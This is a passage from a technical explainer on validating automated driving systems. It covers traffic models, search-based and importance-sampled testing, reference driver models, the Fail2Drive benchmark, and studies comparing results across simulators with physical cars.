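Generators create new scenarios by drawing parameter values from distributions fitted to recordings, or by using a neural network trained on recorded traffic. They can produce any number of tests, but values that are each likely on their own may be impossible in combination. A traffic generator also doesn't determine how the simulator produces camera images, which has its own problems.

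### Replayed and reactive road users

The tester also has to decide whether the other road users respond to the automated car. Olleja and colleagues replayed recorded cut-ins with the human driver's braking removed and a computer model in control, while the other car followed its recorded path whatever the model did. In one event the model did not brake, because without the human's braking its car had already begun to pass the other car by the time the model detected the cut-in. A real driver in the other car might have noticed the car alongside and stayed in lane.

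As in offline tests, a replayed car behind does not slow down when the automated car brakes, which can make a test too hard. Replay can also make a test too easy. If the automated car travels 2 m/s slower than the recorded driver for the five seconds before a cut-in, the gap is 10 m longer than in the recording and the cut-in may no longer be dangerous.

Reactive road users avoid these errors but introduce others. The simplest follow a rule, such as slowing down when the gap ahead is too short for their speed. If they always give way, an automated car that forces itself into gaps will still pass the test. More elaborate ones imitate recorded drivers, sometimes poorly. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a driver model fitted separately to each of 3,279 recorded motorway lane changes. When placed in the same situations,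 the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them.

That model was meant for a car's planning software, not for test traffic, and newer ones may do better. But simulated traffic with the same weakness would cause crashes unrelated to the car under test. Realistic-looking motion does not rule this out. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that a simulated driver can follow a human-like path without taking account of the vehicles around it.

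### Searching for failures

If a tester picks values at random, most runs will be uneventful. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next one. Pass or fail is a poor guide for this, because a thousand passes give no hint where to look. The tester needs a score that also distinguishes a comfortable pass from a narrow one. A common choice is the minimum time to collision, where

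$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

and the score is the lowest value during the run. Suppose the automated car in the example starts to brake after one second, at 5 m/s². With a starting gap of 40 m, the minimum is 3.0 seconds. With 30 m it is 2.0 seconds and with 22 m it is 0.9 seconds. All three runs are passes, but the scores point towards shorter gaps, and at 19 m the car crashes.

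When a scenario has many parameters, the tester can use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the scenarios with the worst scores, combines their values, makes small random changes and runs the results. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) cites AV-Fuzzer, which changed other road users' manoeuvres in this way. In tests of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, AV-Fuzzer found a wider range of dangerous scenarios than random changes did.

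The score determines which failures the search can find. Time to collision is infinite whenever the gap is not closing, so a car that stays 3 m behind another at 120 km/h gets a perfect score. Time to collision also misses needless hard braking when the car ahead is far away, which could cause a rear-end crash. To catch such behaviour, Yousefizadeh and colleagues combined search with metamorphic testing. Their tool looks for combinations of a scenario and a change to it, such as added fog, in which the car most clearly breaks a rule, for example that it should slow down in poor visibility. They applied it to Interfuser, a driving system that runs in CARLA, and experts judged most of the violations to be real safety risks.

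A score can also target one component. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for traffic in which Apollo's perception software missed obstacles. Missed obstacles are easy to score in simulation because the simulator holds the true position of every object. Some of the resulting scenarios ended in collisions, so the missed obstacles affected the driving. The team also tried a score based on activity inside Apollo's neural networks. Measuring it took so long that Apollo would have dropped camera frames, which could have caused perception failures, so they slowed the simulation to a fifth of normal speed.

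A search for failures does not measure how often the car fails. If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, the car does not necessarily crash in 5% of cut-ins. After the first crash at 19 m, the search would try many similar gaps, so all 50 crashes may come from one defect. A longer search would probably find a higher proportion of crashes, although the car would be no worse. Yousefizadeh and colleagues treat measuring failure rates as a separate task that belongs to reliability testing. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the car may have handled the scenarios well or the search may have missed the ones where it fails.

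### Importance sampling

A tester can stage dangerous events far more often than they occur in traffic and still estimate how often the car would crash in traffic. This method, called importance sampling, weights each crash by the frequency of its situation in traffic divided by that situation's frequency in the test.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cut-ins in traffic is dangerous, and the tester makes 1 in 10 dangerous. The weight of a crash in a dangerous cut-in is then

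$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/10} = 0.001$$

If 1,000 runs produce 20 such crashes, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.001}{1{,}000} = 0.00002$$

or 2 in 100,000 cut-ins. The same answer follows more directly. About 100 of the runs were dangerous and a fifth of those ended in a crash, and a fifth of 1 in 10,000 is 2 in 100,000. In ordinary traffic, it would take about a million cut-ins to see 20 crashes.

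The estimate depends directly on the assumed traffic frequency. If the true frequency of dangerous cut-ins is 3 in 10,000, the weight should be 0.003 and the estimate 6 in 100,000. More runs would narrow the statistical uncertainty around the wrong number without revealing the mistake.

The estimate depends heavily on the 900 ordinary cut-ins in the test. A crash in one of them would have a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11, and would raise the estimate from 2 to 113 in 100,000. Even if none of the 900 runs ends in a crash, the crash rate in ordinary cut-ins could still be as high as about 1 in 300 at 95% confidence. The low estimate is therefore credible only if other evidence shows that ordinary cut-ins almost never end in a crash.

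A real scenario contains many decisions by many vehicles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, multiply the weights of all of them:

$$W = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here s_k is the traffic situation at step *k*, u_k is what the surrounding vehicles do next, *P* is the probability of that action in normal traffic and *q* is its probability in the test.

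They trained a neural network to set the test probabilities. Surrounding vehicles drive as in recorded traffic, except that at selected moments the network raises the chance that the most critical vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Such a network is hard to train because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. The team therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest together, which is what "dense" refers to. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, but one trained on all the steps did not.

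The next table shows how many runs the team needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Normal simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km, three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

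In the first test, the trained traffic raised the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000, from 1.58 in 10 million runs to 3.21 in 1,000, but testing became only 2,100 times faster because the crashes' weights varied widely. With equal weights, about 30 crashes would give the required precision, and the trained traffic would produce them in about 9,400 runs. The test took ten times as many runs because a few heavily weighted crashes had a large influence on the result.

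Feng and colleagues checked the method by running 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic and about 3 million in trained traffic. The weighted rates for different types of crash agreed within the precision of the tests. They call the method unbiased, meaning that it gives, on average, the same answer as the normal simulated traffic. The comparison does not test whether that traffic matches real roads.

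There are reasons to doubt that the traffic model matches real traffic. In the motorway tests, surrounding vehicles could brake at 4 m/s² at most, so no car ahead ever made a full emergency stop. Every lane change took one second. The model left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. If the simulated traffic cannot produce a certain kind of crash, weighting the results cannot correct for its absence. In the test-track experiments, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, so those results depend on the same traffic model.

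### Whether a driver could have avoided the crash

Searches and hostile traffic also produce crashes that no driver could have prevented, as in the cut-in with a 15 m gap. To separate these from crashes caused by the car's mistakes, testers run the same scenario with a reference driver, a computer model of an attentive human. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the automated car should have avoided it too.

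UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains two such models. The first, called the competent and careful driver model, uses fixed thresholds. The simulated driver starts to perceive a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The simulated driver brakes 1.15 seconds later at up to 7.6 m/s², provided the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

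In the example, the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, so the model begins to brake after about 1.5 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk by 15 m, and the model needs another 9.5 m to slow to the other car's speed. It therefore avoids a crash if the initial gap was at least 25 m. A driver who reacted half a second sooner and braked equally hard would need only 20 m. If the other car cut in 22 m ahead, a crash would be unavoidable by the model's standard but avoidable by the faster driver's.

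Olleja and colleagues ran the model on their 38 near-crashes. Where it braked at all, it typically did so 0.5 seconds later than the human driver had. It crashed in three events in which the humans had not. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, so the model failed in an eighth of the cases where braking mattered. All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The model's delay is fixed, whereas people react faster when a situation is more urgent.

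The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It avoided every crash, but typically braked 0.7 seconds before the humans did. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before them, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away. Using the first model as the standard may excuse crashes that ordinary drivers avoid, while using the Fuzzy Safety Model may hold an automated car responsible for crashes that a careful human could not have avoided. The sample is small and contains only drivers who escaped by braking, so it is weak evidence of what the best human response would have been.

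Waymo and Delft University of Technology have built a more detailed reference driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) starts from a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means keeping up speed, staying in lane and not colliding.

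The model works in short time steps. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and how quickly the image grows, and it cannot detect growth below a certain rate. It then predicts many possible paths for the vehicle. At first these mostly obey the traffic rules, but once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model includes more dangerous paths. At every step, it calculates how badly the current plan fits these predictions and adds the result to a running total called surprise. When the total reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and adopts the best one.

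In one example, the car ahead brakes suddenly at 54 km/h. The model detects this after 0.6 seconds, takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and needs 0.2 seconds to move a simulated foot to the brake, so it begins to slow down after 1.4 seconds. Unlike the regulation's models, it can also steer and change its plan if the first one does not work.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in driving simulators. In one experiment, an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane at one of three angles. Most people avoided a crash when the angle was steep or shallow, but most crashed at the medium angle. The model also crashed in 82.3% of its runs at that angle. When the team let it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%. They had tuned the model by hand to this experiment and to data on braking behind another car. They then tested it, without further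 tuning, in a scenario where a car turned into the driver's path at a junction. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

Waymo (2026) calls its version ReD and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, predicted only when an attentive person would react, whereas ReD also selects the manoeuvre. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver. The study showed that the model behaves like the participants in the experiments, but not that those participants were careful and competent.

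Judged by this model, an automated car that crashed in the medium-angle swerve would usually be excused. Yet a simplified version of the model that predicted a single exact path for the oncoming car avoided every collision. This was partly luck, because its early swerve could have caused a crash if the oncoming driver had turned back. Still, a car with quicker reactions and better distance measurements may be able to avoid a crash that most people could not. The model's outcomes also vary from run to run, so a tester has to decide how often it must avoid the collision before a crash counts as avoidable.

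The published model handles one other vehicle, which does not react to it, and does not account for fog or darkness. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result. However, Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so others can check the result.

### Fail2Drive: the same road with something unfamiliar

Developers of learned components often train and test on the same kinds of scenario. A high score may then mean only that the network has memorized what to do when a particular object appears. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this in CARLA with 100 pairs of routes averaging 219 m. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same road, starting positions and traffic, but with one unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. The changes fall into 17 classes.

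The team ran seven learned models three times each. The table gives the percentage of routes completed successfully.

| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6% |
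| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Average | 63.0 | 48.0 | 15.0 | 22.8% |

The headline figure of 22.8% is the average of the relative falls in success. In percentage points, average success fell by 15.0, from 63.0% to 48.0%. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also gives the formula as a relative change. A model with a small relative fall can still drive poorly. Orion had the smallest fall but failed on more than half of the unfamiliar routes. TransFuser++ completed the most unfamiliar routes, although its relative fall was twice as large as Orion's.

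The drop in performance depended heavily on the type of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined success rate and driving score into one number for the four strongest models. It fell by 53.6% when the car had to do something new, such as wait at a completely blocked road, by 33.6% when it had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 7.2% when it only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different. Irrelevant objects beside the road had the least effect.

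Some failures suggest that the models had learned particular cues instead of a general concept of an obstacle. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its mistakes. Its combined score at roadworks fell from 100 to zero when the team removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. All four models drove into a wall across the road, including TransFuser++, which has a lidar. Most of the walls carried a full-size picture of a road, but a picture does not change the distance a lidar measures.

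Some recorded failures were not dangerous. With snow or stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It still recognized the signs, but CARLA penalized it for stopping too far from the line.

The pairs isolate the effect of a change well, because a difficult junction or heavy traffic affects both routes. The team also extended a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's data until it could handle the new scenarios. This driver completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all were solvable. Its developers knew the scenarios in advance, so the result does not show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises.

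The 100 pairs are split among 17 classes, about six each, so the results for single classes are rough. The average also depends on the mix of classes, and would have been worse with more blocked roads and fewer altered stop signs. Like the number of crashes in a search, the 22.8% does not estimate how much more often a car would fail in traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to CARLA and say that success there would not be enough to establish robustness on real roads.

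### Coverage

If a car passes all 500 scenarios on a list, a developer cannot infer how it will handle a scenario outside the list without separate evidence that it responds the same way to similar situations. In Fail2Drive, removing a few cones was enough to make the models respond differently.

Tests can also miss failures within a listed scenario. If a car passes the cut-in test with starting gaps of 25 m and 30 m, it will probably brake adequately at 27 m too, because the required deceleration changes smoothly with the gap. But a neural network's response to an image need not change smoothly. At 27 m, the other car might cover a lane marking in a way that causes a perception error.

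Scenario tests can also leave out combinations of conditions. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes scenarios in six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. Their study varied two of the six. If each layer had ten possible values, there would be a million combinations. Testers can instead require every pair of values from different layers to occur together at least once, which takes little more than 100 tests. But these tests can easily miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a cut-in at dusk on a newly marked lane.

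Scenario lists also tend to test a narrow range of driving behavior. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticize scenario tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting the rest of driving. For example, a car that slowed to 40 km/h on the motorway whenever another car came near would do very well in the cut-in tests.

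A tester can estimate how much a list leaves out by sorting recorded events into types. According to a statistical rule known as the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event is of a type not yet seen is roughly

$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of events}}$$

If 10,000 recorded conflicts include 50 types that occurred only once, about 1 in 200 future conflicts will be of a type not in the recordings. This estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the types, and it holds only for the roads and conditions recorded. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be. A car that passed every scenario on the list but crashed in a tenth of the conflicts of new types would have 1 additional crash in every 2,000 conflicts.

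## The same tests in different simulators and on physical vehicles

A car may pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same simulator, driving software and settings. Engineers call such a test flaky. One likely cause is timing. The driving software and the simulator often run as separate programs that exchange images and commands, and when the computer is briefly busy, a command arrives late. At 20 frames a second, a one-frame delay lasts 50 milliseconds, and a car at 72 km/h travels 1 m in that time. The next image then comes from a slightly different place, the network steers slightly differently, and in a closed loop the difference can grow.

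Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated a simulation five times with identical settings and got different trajectories. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a study by Amini and colleagues found that flaky tests are quite common in simulated driving and that their causes are generally hard to identify or control.

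### How many times to run a test

Small differences between runs matter most when the car is close to failing. *Simulator Ensembles* tested three lane-keeping networks on 16 fairly easy roads, ten times each in three simulators. No run failed, and the variation in cross-track error stayed below 0.7 m. The paper calls this low because a run failed only when the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the lane centre. But on a harder road, where the car typically strays 2 m, a variation of that size would determine whether a run passed or failed.

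If a car fails a test in 20% of runs, it will probably pass a single run, and it will pass five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure rate reported with the number of runs is therefore more informative than a single pass or fail result.

Search-based testing makes single runs even less reliable, because the search keeps the worst results. If a search tries 1,000 roads and the car has a 2% chance of failing on each, the search will report about 20 failures by chance, even though those roads are no harder than the other 980. If the tester reruns those 20 roads, the car will most likely complete them all.

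Repeated runs vary both in a simulator and on a physical car, but for different reasons, such as a busy computer in the simulator and a patch of sunlight on the real road. There is no reason to expect these to cause failures equally often, so even a failure rate from many simulated runs needs to be compared with physical runs before anyone can treat it as an estimate for the real car.

### One road in three simulators

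In one example from *Simulator Ensembles*, a network kept its lane on a 70 m road with three bends in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey Car and in BeamNG, which models how a car's body deforms. The perturbation tests described earlier used a different network for each simulator. Here the developers had trained one network on images from all three, so differences between networks can't explain the result.

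Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) report in *Mind the Gap!* that Borg and colleagues had earlier found low agreement between test results from two simulators. Neither comparison included a physical car.

The ensemble team built a search for roads on which the simulators agree. It runs every candidate road in two simulators and records the largest cross-track error in each. The search favours roads that produce large, similar errors in both simulators and differ from those already tried.

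To check the results, the team grouped the failures by the number and sharpness of the road's turns, took up to three roads from each group, and ran each road five times in the third simulator. A failure counted as "valid" only if the car failed all five times. Of the failures from the two-simulator search, 70% were valid, compared with 47% from searches in a single simulator. Digital siblings, a method that searches separately in two simulators and then exchanges the roads, reached 65%.

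The comparison somewhat favours the two-simulator search. A road from that search had to fail five times in one further simulator, while a road from a single-simulator search had to fail five times in each of two. A road on which the car fails in 95% of runs would meet the five-run requirement 77% of the time and the ten-run requirement 60% of the time. Part of the difference between 70% and 47% could therefore come from the stricter requirement. In the same search time, a single-simulator search in Udacity found about as many valid failures for DAVE-2 as the best pair did, but also many more invalid ones.

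The results also varied greatly with the pair of simulators. For DAVE-2, 99% of the failures that occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey Car also occurred in Udacity, but only 55% of those shared by BeamNG and Udacity also occurred in Donkey Car. BeamNG and Donkey Car may be a particularly good pair, or DAVE-2 may fail more easily in Udacity, so that most failures from any source would also occur there. For a third network, TCP, which also receives planned waypoints, only 25% of the failures shared by BeamNG and Donkey Car occurred in Udacity, while 80% of those shared by BeamNG and Udacity occurred in Donkey Car. A developer therefore can't use results from one network to pick the best pair for another.

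### What agreement between simulators proves

If a car fails in three simulators, a bug or quirk in just one of them cannot fully explain the failures. This helps an engineer decide whether to debug the car or the simulator.

How much a second simulator adds to the evidence depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose each simulator wrongly reports a failure on 20% of roads. If the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of roads. If they have the same cause, both will be wrong on the same 20%, and the second simulator adds nothing. Udacity and Donkey Car are both built with the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share some mistakes. The team also deliberately gave all three simulators the same sunny weather and the same asphalt road across green grass, so none of the tests can reveal a failure that occurs only with worn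 paint or low sun.

The majority can be right for the wrong reason, too. The sharpest bend on the 70 m road has a curvature of 0.24. If the unit is per metre, its radius is

$$\frac{1}{0.24} = 4.2 \text{ m}$$

which is tighter than an ordinary car can turn. Leaving the lane there would then reveal little about the network, and Udacity's pass would be the strange result. Agreement between simulators does not replace a check that a competent driver could have managed the road.

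Requiring simulators to agree on a failure reduces false alarms but can make the driving system seem safer than it is. If only one of three simulators models some property of the real car well, such as how the tyres slip, a real failure may appear only in that simulator, and the search will give it low priority. The team also does not check the roads on which every simulator reports a pass.

Here, "valid" means that a third simulator produced the same test result. Biagiola and colleagues, who developed digital siblings, compared the siblings' results with those of a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular physical system. They found that two simulators together predicted failures in the twin better than either did alone. But the twin is also a simulation, so its agreement with the physical car has to be measured too.

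### A full-size car on a closed track

Fremont and colleagues ran test cases in simulation, then selected some to run on a track with a full-size automated car. They wrote the scenarios and safety requirements in a formal language so that software could generate the cases and judge the results.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 8 | 5 | 3 |
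| Pass | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The car was unsafe in 63% of the track runs that repeated a simulated failure and safe in 93% of those that repeated a simulated pass. The simulation gave three false alarms and missed one unsafe run. A track run was nine times as likely to be unsafe after a simulated failure as after a simulated pass, so the simulation clearly helped predict the real car's behavior.

The exact shares are much less certain. At 95% confidence, five out of eight is compatible with a true rate between 24% and 91%, and one unsafe run in 15 with a rate of up to 32%. These ranges assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one test case are not fully independent.

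The simulation may also miss most real failures. Five of the six unsafe track runs had failed in simulation, but that proportion depends on how many simulated failures and passes the team repeated on the track. In most simulation campaigns, passes greatly outnumber failures. If a campaign produced 20 failures and 980 passes, and the rates in the table applied, about 12 of the failures would recur on the track and about 65 of the passes would turn out to be unsafe. Most of the real failures would then be among the simulated passes, which nobody had a reason to repeat.

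That calculation is pessimistic if the simulated passes repeated on the track were closer to failure than typical ones. A team can find out by repeating a fairly large random sample of simulated passes on the track. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes are unsafe in reality, it would need about 300 track runs with no unsafe runs among them.

### A model car and its digital twin

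Small cars make it practical to run hundreds of physical tests. Stocco and colleagues ran a 1:16-scale Donkey Car at up to 5 km/h on an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide, with no traffic. They built the digital twin from a high-resolution photograph of the track and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real one.

The physical car had no instrument for measuring its distance from the centre of the track, so the team estimated this distance from the camera images. They trained one network to make simulated images look real, then trained another to predict the car's position from the converted images, with the simulator's exact positions as labels. On real images with known positions, the average error was 2.3 cm, or 4% of the track's width.

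In normal conditions, the steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, but the cars' positions on the track were not. The physical car drove less smoothly and corrected its path more often. A tester who compared only steering angles would have concluded that the simulation was faithful. Offline tests of lane keeping have the same weakness.

The team then provoked failures with 19 image corruptions, each at five intensities. Three networks each drove one lap under every condition in both settings, for 285 pairs of runs. The table separates laps in which the car left the track briefly from those in which it did not return.

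| Network | Setting | Completed | Left and returned | Left for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 38 | 16 | 41 |
| DAVE-2 | Physical | 29 | 9 | 57 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 32 | 17 | 46 |
| Chauffeur | Physical | 27 | 2 | 66 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 18 | 12 | 65 |
| Epoch | Physical | 23 | 4 | 68 |
| All three | Simulated | 88 | 45 | 152 |
| All three | Physical | 79 | 15 | 191 |

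Stocco and colleagues conclude that failures were more frequent and more severe in the physical tests. The difference in frequency is small, with 206 physical failures against 197 simulated ones, and Epoch failed less often in the physical tests than in simulation. Severity differed much more clearly, as the simulated car returned to the track after 45 of its 197 failures and the physical car after 15 of its 206.

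The team reports that 58% of the pairs had the same severity score. This score also depends on where along the track the car failed, so it understates agreement on the simple question of pass or fail. The published counts make it possible to estimate that agreement. Of 86 simulated passes, 61 were also passes on the physical track and 25 were not, a false-confidence rate of 29%. About 18 of the 197 simulated failures, or 9%, were false alarms. (These figures are approximate because one of the tables lists 88 simulated passes instead of 86.)

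Pass and fail verdicts therefore agreed in about 85% of pairs. But most runs failed in both settings, and with these failure rates the verdicts would have agreed in about 59% of pairs by chance. Any of these networks would fail on images with many of the strongest corruptions, so agreement on those is easy to achieve.

The false-confidence rate also differed greatly between networks. Of the 37 tests DAVE-2 passed in simulation, it failed 16 on the physical car, while Epoch failed only one of its 19. So no single rate describes how often results from this simulator carry over to this car.

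All these figures are hard to interpret because Stocco and colleagues trained each network separately for each setting, on 30 laps of human driving in that setting. The DAVE-2 network tested in simulation therefore had the same design as the one tested on the track but different parameters. Two networks trained on the same physical laps might also have failed under different corruptions, and the team did not measure how often this happens. They also ran each condition only once per setting, so some of the mismatches could be due to chance.

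#### Adversarial patterns and test selection

With adversarial patterns, the difference was reversed, with more failures in simulation than in the physical tests. The team added a pattern designed to push each network's steering left or right, in 12 configurations per network. DAVE-2 left the track every time in both settings. Chauffeur failed in eight of the 12 simulated runs and none of the physical ones, while Epoch failed in all 12 simulated runs and ten of the physical ones. The physical result was no worse than the simulated one in any configuration.

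Stocco and colleagues suggest that simulated images are easier to attack because their pixels are clean and predictable, and that developers can reliably test for such attacks in simulation alone. No physical result was worse than its simulated counterpart in 36 pairs, but the results support a weaker claim because the true rate of worse physical results could still be around 8%, and the pairs cover only one kind of attack on one track.

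The team also looked for a way to tell which simulated passes would fail in reality. They measured each network's uncertainty by running it many times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and recording how much the steering angle varied. A tester who physically repeated only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would run 42 tests, skip the other 44, and find 21 of the 25 that fail in reality.

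The paper reports that 5% of severe failures were missed, but the four missed failures are 5% of all the simulated passes and 19% of the 21 severe failures among those passes. The stated saving of about 13 hours is also doubtful, because 44 tests at the stated average of five minutes each take less than four hours. The result is still useful for deciding which tests to repeat first, but it gives less support for leaving the others out.

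### One car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco avoided the problem of separately trained networks by running the same two driving systems in software-in-the-loop simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully physical tests. The end-to-end system, a version of DAVE-2, was trained on nearly 180,000 images from the real camera and learned to follow the lane and move aside for obstacles. The modular system found obstacles by grouping nearby points from a lidar-type depth sensor, then used a conventional planner to choose a path around them.

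In N1, two obstacles stood on straight stretches, where the car could see them in good time. In N2, one obstacle stood on a bend and another immediately after it, which gave the car less warning. A third scenario, G, took place in another room, with a cluttered background, a different floor colour and narrower lane markings. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| Scenario | System | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
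|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| N1 | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| N2 | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| N2 | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| G | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| G | Modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In N2, simulation ranked the two systems in the wrong order. A developer who relied on it would have rejected the end-to-end system, which never failed on the physical track, and chosen the modular one, which failed half the time. Simulation therefore gave a false alarm about the end-to-end system and false confidence in the modular one. In the new room, it gave false confidence in the end-to-end system as well, which completed every simulated lap but left the physical lane each time, after little more than a third of the track.

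The simulation results were correct for N1, the easy scenario, where results agreed perfectly across all four settings. If the team had tested only N1, they would have found no sign of a reality gap.

The team also compared the paths using the Fréchet distance. If two people walked the two paths, one on each, free to change speed but not to turn back, this distance would be the length of the shortest rope that could connect them the whole way. For the end-to-end system in N2, it was 3.25 m between simulated and physical runs and 0.30 m between mixed-reality and physical runs. However, the simulated car left the lane less than halfway round, so much of the 3.25 m may come from the part of the path it never drove. If so, the distance largely repeats the information in the failure count.

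### Images, motors and obstacle positions

To find out why the verdicts differed, the team compared the simulated and physical cars' movements and sensor data separately. To compare movements, they replayed the physical car's recorded commands in simulation. The physical car turned with a radius of 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right, while the simulated car's radius was 0.98 m in both directions. The designers had probably tuned the simulated car on right turns, and it did not reproduce the physical car's weaker left turn.

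In three-second runs with the same throttle, the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further than the physical one but at an average speed 70% lower, which is impossible if both figures cover the same three seconds. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the errors in movement nearly vanished, as expected, because those tests used the physical car's own motion.

In N2, however, the end-to-end system failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs, just as it had in simulation. Those runs used the physical motors and tyres but simulated images, and the failures disappeared once the images came from the real camera. The false alarm must therefore have come mainly from the images, which makes sense for a network trained on real ones. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the simulated images scored about 0.2 against the real ones.

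The success in the simulated new room is harder to explain, because the network received the same kind of unrealistic image there. The team attributes it to the simulator's static scenery, which they think hid the change of room. The simulator included the new floor and lane markings, but the physical camera also saw unfamiliar surroundings and changing light. The team didn't test this explanation, but could do so by covering the real background with plain screens and repeating the physical runs.

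#### Removing perception from the modular system

A modular system allows a more direct experiment. As described earlier, the team bypassed the perception software and gave the planner the true obstacle positions from the tracking cameras. The planner and everything after it stayed the same, so if the planner or motors had caused the failures in N2, the car should have kept failing.

| Source of obstacle positions | Failures, physical | Failures, simulated | Distance between paths |
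|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own perception | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.37 m |
| True positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 m |

Using the true positions stopped the failures and made the simulated and physical paths much more alike. The planner and control software could therefore handle the scenario, and the remaining difference in movement was too small to cause a failure. The weakness had not shown up in simulation because the virtual depth sensor produced clean data.

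"Perception" could refer to several faults here. The team attributes the failures to obstacles that appeared late. But the planner had the true positions from the start, even for an obstacle that no sensor could yet see round the bend. The experiment therefore does not show whether better clustering software would have prevented the failures, or whether the car needed a different sensor or a lower speed. A test that gave the planner each true position only once the obstacle came into view would separate these possibilities.

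### Results of the mixed-reality tests

Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests in all six rows of the table. In N2, the types of failure also matched for the modular system, with two collisions and two lane departures in each setting. The collisions happened at the same obstacle as on the physical track, but the lane departures were in slightly different places. The vehicle-in-the-loop failures happened at a different obstacle, so they were not a milder version of the physical ones.

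The success of mixed reality in the new room is not very surprising. The end-to-end system failed there because of the surroundings, which the real camera filmed in both settings. Mixed reality made only the obstacles virtual. The modular result in N2 is stronger evidence, because those failures concerned the obstacles themselves, and the virtual obstacles caused as many failures as the real ones.

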